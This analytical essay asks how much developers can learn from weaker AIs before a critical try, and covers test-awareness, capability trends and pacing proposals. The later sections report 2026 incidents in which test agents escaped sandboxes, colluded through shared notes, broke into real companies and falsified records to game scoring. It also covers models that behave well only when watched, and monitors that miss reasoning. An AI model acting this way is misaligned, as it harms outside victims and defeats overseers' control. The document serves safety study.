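Realistic tests of a capable AI may be difficult to run because the AI might recognise when it is being tested, a problem rocket engineers never had. A crash-test dummy only needs to weigh about as much as a person, because the car behaves the same way with either inside. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a spacecraft whose software contains a switch that is on during every test and off whenever astronauts are aboard, and that affects many other parts of the program in ways nobody can inspect. Engineers could learn little about a real flight from testing that spacecraft. An AI's ability to recognise tests could act as the same kind of switch.

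Yudkowsky explains the worry with two human examples. Lending a stranger ten dollars does not show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because a sensible thief would repay the ten. Watching how a boy behaves does not show a city how he would behave as its dictator, because the adults watching him are bigger than he is. In both cases the test is safe, and that makes it different from the dangerous situation. An AI that is too weak to take over will not try yet if it reasons correctly, and its good behaviour will look the same as that of an AI that would never try.

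Suppose that one in five AIs of some type would turn on people if it could, and that each test has an even chance of exposing such an AI. After an AI passes one test, the chance that it is one of these falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent. After it passes ten independent tests, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. But if the dangerous AIs recognise every test and behave well during it, the chance stays at 20 percent however many tests the AI passes.

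The bull calf reared alone is a milder case. It hides nothing when it lets children scratch its head, and it changes because it grows up. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could also change without ever having pretended. Better lie detection would not help with such a change, because the AI might follow its instructions sincerely in every test. It might then spend months at work talking to thousands of copies of itself, meet arguments that no test had included, and change its mind.

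Marks gave the main reply to the worry about pretence in a 2022 comment. An AI has to learn to deceive and will probably be bad at it for a while, so developers should see clumsy attempts first. Carlsmith likewise expects that developers might catch AIs trying to take over and learn from it. Finding out whether this has begun to happen takes experiments and incident reports, and developers now measure how often their models can tell a test from real use. The danger is that developers will train against the clumsy attempts. This might remove the deception or only the clumsiness, and developers would find it hard to know which.

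Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it could reveal that an AI is misaligned even if its behaviour is perfect. A reader replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would catch up.

### How much transfers, and what would settle it

By 2026 hardly anyone in this dispute denied that there will be critical tries, or that people can learn something before them. People disagreed about how much of what they learn from harmless AIs will apply to dangerous ones. Several readers of the essay said this is a question of degree. The historical cases can't answer it. Those cases show that lessons from a laboratory can fail in space, and that they can also hold there, as in the moon landing.

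Yudkowsky thinks the step from AIs that can't kill everyone to AIs that can will be much larger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, and he calls the opposite view stupid. He asserts this more than he argues for it, though he gives reasons elsewhere. In the 2022 list, he allowed that developers could deliberately provoke a future problem in a weak AI to study it. To rely on this, they would have to foresee every problem that will matter, produce each one early, and find solutions that still work on the stronger AI. He doubts they can do all of this, especially for problems that depend on an AI really having the option to defeat its makers.

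A reader who works from the research on forecasting argued that anyone who says one future step will differ in kind from all the earlier ones should give a specific reason. Almost nothing is entirely without precedent, and forecasters usually do better when they look for similar cases than when they expect a sudden break. The same reader said it would be important evidence if safety researchers at the leading companies found that they learn a great deal from one model to the next.

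Gradual progress in AI doesn't guarantee a warning before a disaster. One reader imagined physicists who fear that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, so they test one a tenth as big, then one two-tenths as big, and so on. If the danger begins at a threshold, the small tests don't reduce it. Smaller steps reduce the risk only when each step helps predict what the next will do, for example through a temperature that rises with the size of the explosion. Christiano and Marks need a warning of that kind for AI, and their best candidate is early, clumsy deception.

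The positions imply different standards of evidence.

| Writer | How much transfers | What would count as good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Some, but far too little | An understanding of why a method should work, as solid as the physics behind a space probe |
| Christiano and Marks | Enough to change the odds substantially | Methods that go on working as models become more capable, and early problems that resemble later ones |
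| Carlsmith | An open question | Safe settings that resemble the dangerous one, and signs that AIs aren't working against the tests |
| Kokotajlo | Too little under present plans | Realistic tests that an AI can't recognise, backed by evidence from inside the model |

An experiment could narrow some of these disagreements. Researchers could develop an alignment method on one generation of models, write it down, and apply it unchanged to the next two generations. If it kept failing, Christiano and Marks would have reason to expect less from preparation. Continued success would probably not persuade Yudkowsky, because every one of those models would still be too weak to kill everyone.

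He could also point out that so few generations give weak statistical evidence. If the method worked on five new generations in a row, and each counted as an independent trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, by the same reasoning as the upper bound for reactors. Dog breeders have had thousands of generations to learn what carries over to the next litter.

Many of the more hopeful writers expect AIs only slightly more capable than people to do much of the work on aligning stronger ones. One reader complained that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention this plan, although it may be the most common reason for hope. The plan could make the critical try come sooner, but it wouldn't remove it. People have to decide whether to trust the AIs' answers before asking them to solve alignment, and an AI that wanted to mislead people would have its best opportunity then.

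## How much time AI development leaves for correction

Marks's hopes for learning from weaker AIs depend partly on how long people have with each generation before the next arrives. A herder could spend a lifetime with cattle much like his father's, but AI developers have only months with each new model.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year on an index in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Epoch's researchers have counted 17 changes of lead since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

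These figures partly measure competition. If three evenly matched companies each released a better model every five months, the lead could change about every seven weeks. The time between a company's own releases matters more for correction, because companies learn mostly from their own models. That interval can also be short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

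### Longer tasks

A count of releases leaves out how much stronger each model is. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates this with a "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

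The method gave fairly stable results for a while. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. But the best models then began to be too capable for the tasks to measure well. Cotra, who had compared AI to a lion cub and now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative but warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. METR regards any estimate above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

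Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR researchers added in November. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse when success was hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs a lot of this kind of judgement, so AIs may speed up the building of stronger models more than the work of making them safe.

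### AIs that help to build AIs

Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could shorten the intervals further. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need some independent support.

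OpenAI uses a narrower measure of whether an agent can finish a research task without help. Its researchers estimate in *Research acceleration* that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work.

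The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October with access to internal data and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

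METR's estimate calls for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement, although METR had no obvious reason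 to exaggerate.

### Many tries, few rounds of correction

AI developers get many tries. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, which comes to about 300 billion in four months. A million herders who each handled an animal ten times a day would need more than eighty years to have as many encounters.

In those eighty years, the cattle would go through about sixteen generations with little change in strength, so the herders could keep correcting how they handled the same kind of animal. In the developers' four months, the time horizon of the best models would double. Developers may therefore have too few tries at one level of ability before models reach the next.

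Some faults take days to correct, while others might require developers to retrain a model. The table shows how many consecutive rounds of correction would fit into one doubling of the time horizon. The lengths of the rounds are assumptions.

| Time for the horizon to double | Rounds of two weeks | Rounds of six weeks | Rounds of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months (the trend from 2019) | 15 | 5 | 1.2 |
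| Four months (recent estimates) | 9 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Two months (if the recent pace doubled) | 4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

When the number is below one, the next level arrives before developers have fixed the fault at the current one. People took far longer than six months to trace brucellosis to goats, but the goats changed little in that time.

The calculation is rough. A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as dangerous, and a fix that works at one level may keep working at the next. Developers can also work on many faults at once, though this helps least with faults that take months to notice.

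### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's answer to this problem is iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems step by step to learn from their use before building stronger ones. In 2019, it instead held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would misuse it. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains that withholding a model in this way suits a world in which very capable AI arrives in one sudden jump, and people can prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

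Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual release also gives the public, officials and institutions time to see what AI can do and to adapt their laws and habits. He added that slower progress is easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

OpenAI has learned unexpected things from this method. After it let outside developers use GPT-3, it worried mainly about political disinformation, but in a 2022 review it reported stopping people who misused the model in many other ways, such as advertising dubious medical products. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing the update three days later after users complained. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly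 off.

A staged release can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and let selected partners use it to find and fix bugs before the public had access. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record.

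Iterative deployment rests on the assumption that each step is small. If the next model is only slightly stronger than this one, most of what people learn from this one will still apply. The assumption is less likely to hold when a company uses its strongest models internally long before it releases them. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's staff could learn from these models while the public could not. Delaying a release has the same drawback if development continues during the delay, because people outside the company then face one large step instead of several small ones.

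### The case that there is more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners got little benefit from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took about forty years.

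Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI has to behave well in small matters before people trust it with large ones. In their example, someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and they would not put such a system in charge of anything important. Yudkowsky's stranger who repays ten dollars is the obvious objection, since an AI might behave well in small matters only to win trust. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, regard deliberate deception by an AI as an engineering problem that developers can detect and manage.

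In-house data also suggest that AI does worse at real work than on tests. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, eight months after METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The gap is large, though the two figures come from different kinds of task and don't contradict each other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that real-world horizons are much shorter, and that at 80 percent reliability OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. If he is right, each level of real ability lasts longer than the table above assumes.

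Anthropic's own estimates were also lower until recently. In September it put the speed-up of its research at 1.5 times or more, and later at 1.7, below the sustained doubling it would count as a dramatic acceleration. Evidence from METR has since made these estimates less reassuring, because its figure of 1.9 is close to two, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold.

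Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050. The survey's definition required an AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical, so an AI could greatly speed up AI research without meeting it. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

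Slow adoption is the strongest of these arguments for most of the economy, but it applies least to AI companies. Their engineers can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without an outside customer's approval, and they already value such tools highly. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals will take decades to adopt AI, even if the companies that build it take weeks.

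### The case that there is less

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI would soon automate much AI research and that progress could then outrun safety work. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, so that the option would exist. The letter is often mistaken for a call to slow down immediately. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world currently lacks such tools. A company that slows down alone falls behind, which is why Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a comparison to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain by cooperating each have a reason not to.

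Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the same month. He argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

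Amodei thinks slowing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Those models could not deceive or cheat to any significant degree. Because today's models can, he calls them an almost endless source of insight, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, extra time is most useful when AI is strong enough to show the dangerous faults but too weak to do irreparable harm with them.

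He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The others need help from governments, partly because the law restricts agreements between competitors.

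Some people expect even less time. Christiano, whose hopes for breeding docile AI depended on small, supervised steps, responded to METR's report by predicting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He warns against treating that year as the default and wants people to have plans that would work if it takes longer. These forecasts differ from a median of 2050 partly because of how people define the milestone, and partly because little is known about what happens once AI does most of the research.

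### What has come of the proposals

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut on record. Amodei's stake in the race is a good reason to want someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't make his warning false.

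In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AIs improving AI, and a power to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He did not say what those levels should be. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new model or using it internally. That would cover the period before release, which iterative deployment misses.

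Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, a round of correction takes six weeks, and the full wait is added to each doubling time. A 14-day wait then raises the number of rounds per doubling from about 2.9 to 3.2. A 90-day wait raises it to about 5, roughly what developers had when the horizon doubled every seven months. The real gain would be smaller, because people and older models would keep developing the next model during the wait.

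Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company used the time to move staff to security and alignment, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has paused the general release of new advanced models too (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Finding so many problems suggests that extra weeks are useful, but it also shows how many faults had built up at the earlier pace. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if its rivals don't follow.

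Evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic, and the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September encourages similar arrangements elsewhere. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that an unwilling company would find it hard to manipulate risk reports.

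Other critics want a ban instead of a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects even a pause, arguing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. The accord has no legal force, and the other limits he wants on the pace of development still depend on companies choosing to keep them.

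## What was learned from AI agents' failures in 2026

Extra time between models helps only if developers notice what went wrong and correct it. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) attacked real organisations while their developers were testing them. People survived these failures, and the developers published a good deal about them. But the developers often found out late, and one early fix stopped working after about two days.

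### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI restarted ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well its models can attack software. In each test, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents on isolated computers and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

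Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and the agents rarely gave up. On 8 July a stuck agent began leaving notes in a service that all the agents used to install software, and other agents found them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

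Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents agreed to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the attempt.

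This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they tried to find out how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's systems. About 700 took part. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained the flag.

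Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents in the same kind of test set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While cleaning up the next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

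OpenAI therefore found the break-in because the agents also attacked OpenAI. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### Warnings from April to July

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first known case of an agent writing its own file to the shared service was on 20 April. On 8 May an agent tried to get around the internet block because its task depended on files it could not reach. On 12 May another left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service. Around that time an OpenAI team saw the notes and some of the forbidden internet access, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not learn how serious this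 was.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and probe the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept working, and late on 4 July they overloaded the service and it failed. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took it offline, closed the route the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, and had a new message board later the same day.

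In Eshnunna, the ward had to warn the owner of a dangerous ox, but OpenAI had no equivalent. One team saw the trouble in May, a different group had to act on it in July, and nobody had made sure that the warning reached the second group.

With the repair, OpenAI also made the same mistake as an owner who kept putting up new fences for Grandin's post-pushing bull. It fixed the barriers around the agents but did not correct the model's behavior. The agents that returned on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed that training, it found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for probing its surroundings and cheating, and had done both more often as training went on.

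### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its tests of hacking ability the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day, a search of 141,006 test runs had shown that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. An outside company had built the tests, and the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

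In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a made-up company that shared its name with a real one. The model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and within about an hour 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials stolen from the firm to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

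Anthropic told two of the organisations on 27 July but had not reached the third when it published its account three days later. Neither of the two had noticed anything.

A month later the number was four. While collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including records of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Meanwhile, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

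### How long the failures went unnoticed

The table sets out the main cases in the order in which they began.

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it became public | Who was harmed | What changed | Did something similar happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real targets | January | August | September | Outside organisations | Anthropic searched far more records | Yes, from April |
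| Three Claude models break into real systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Three organisations | Anthropic halted hacking tests, then set stricter rules for outside testers | Newer models still did similar things in simulations |
| OpenAI agents share notes and reach the internet | From May | One team in late May, incident leaders by 20 July | 5 August | OpenAI | OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July | Yes, by 8 July |
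| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face, and a customer of the cloud company Modal | OpenAI blocked the test, locked away the model, paused some training and extended its monitoring | Yes, though less seriously, in September |

The detection lags can be compared with the roughly 75 days between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Where Anthropic gave only the month, the table below shows the shortest and longest possible lag.

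| Failure | Detection lag | Lag as a multiple of 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's message board, from the first note to the incident team's response | 69 days | 0.9 |
| Anthropic's breaches, from the earliest in April | 85 to 114 days | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Early Opus 4.6, from January | 182 to 242 days | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Only the break-in at Hugging Face was discovered in much less time than passes between one model and the next. By the time Anthropic learned what an early Opus 4.6 had done in January, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had done similar things. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model released six to eight months later can handle tasks about three to four times as long. Developers who find a fault that late are correcting a model that has already been replaced, and have to hope that the correction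 also works for its successors.

The shortest lag was shorter than the others partly because of who the victims were. Hugging Face, a technology company that monitors its own systems, shut the agents out two days after they got in. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked noticed nothing, and Anthropic learned of the breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

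### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused some training of the models it planned to release. Nolan (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning that many of its models write out before they act, but not in the tests that went wrong. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the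 monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on it.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents that respond to a broken task by reporting the fault, asking for clarification or stopping. Previously, an agent could earn a reward by finding a way around the problem. The new training deals with a cause of the failure, whereas rebuilding the software service only removed one opportunity for it.

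Anthropic added tests modelled on its incidents, made its test environments more secure and set conditions for outside testers who use its unreleased models without safeguards. It also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Despite these changes, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Soon afterwards it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

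The September failure was much smaller than the one in July, and OpenAI reacted within days. It is fair to count that as progress, but September was also the third time in four months that OpenAI's agents reached the internet after the company had tried to stop them. The decision to shelve a finished product is better evidence of learning than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a fault it had found in its own tests, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company.

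OpenAI also made a proposal in September on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case forces a company to state its assumptions, which outsiders can then challenge, but it may not reveal that an assumption is false. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its computers before July, and the agents escaped through software flaws that nobody knew about, so a safety case from the week before the break-in could have looked sound.

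### Whether developers can trust what they see

Developers can learn from a failure only if they can find out what happened and why. In 2026 they had unusually good records, including the agents' written reasoning, but still changed their minds about the causes.

In July, Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It said the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation because their instructions told them so, and it was reassured that the research model had stopped by itself. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thinks that Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points during the attack and made it clearer that the targets were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt. They also reran the research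 model, and it did not stop in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in July may have been luck.

The explanation of the Hugging Face attack also changed. In July the agents seemed to have been looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported this and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". A month later, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program, and that many already believed their tasks had no answers. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive whoever marks their work.

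A fault may also be too rare to show up in tests. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a thousand test runs would have a 96 percent chance of showing no break-in. The risk was probably higher in the runs where the connection was open, but Anthropic didn't know it was open in any of them. It says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no proper solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

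The models' ability to recognise tests makes this harder. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In a large set of artificial scenarios, the share of cases in which it took such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, it behaved better when it thought it was in a test than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

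Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it treated real companies as part of an exercise. It behaved worse as a result, because a model has permission to attack in an exercise. Anthropic has since put Mythos 5 and newer models through a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for the real world. If the 30 percent rate did carry over, the chance of at least one harmful action in ten independent opportunities would be about 97 percent.

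The agents' written reasoning has been the best source of evidence so far. In July, they wrote candidly about cheating, and METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. But they did try to falsify the record of their actions to fool the automatic scoring, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications. Part of the record was therefore already unreliable in the first large incident that outsiders studied.

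A model's reasoning can also mislead when the model isn't trying to disguise anything. Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model argued so persuasively that nothing around it was real. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI has said that monitoring the written reasoning of Astra, its next flagship model, became less reliable. If that continues, later failures will be harder to explain than the one in July.

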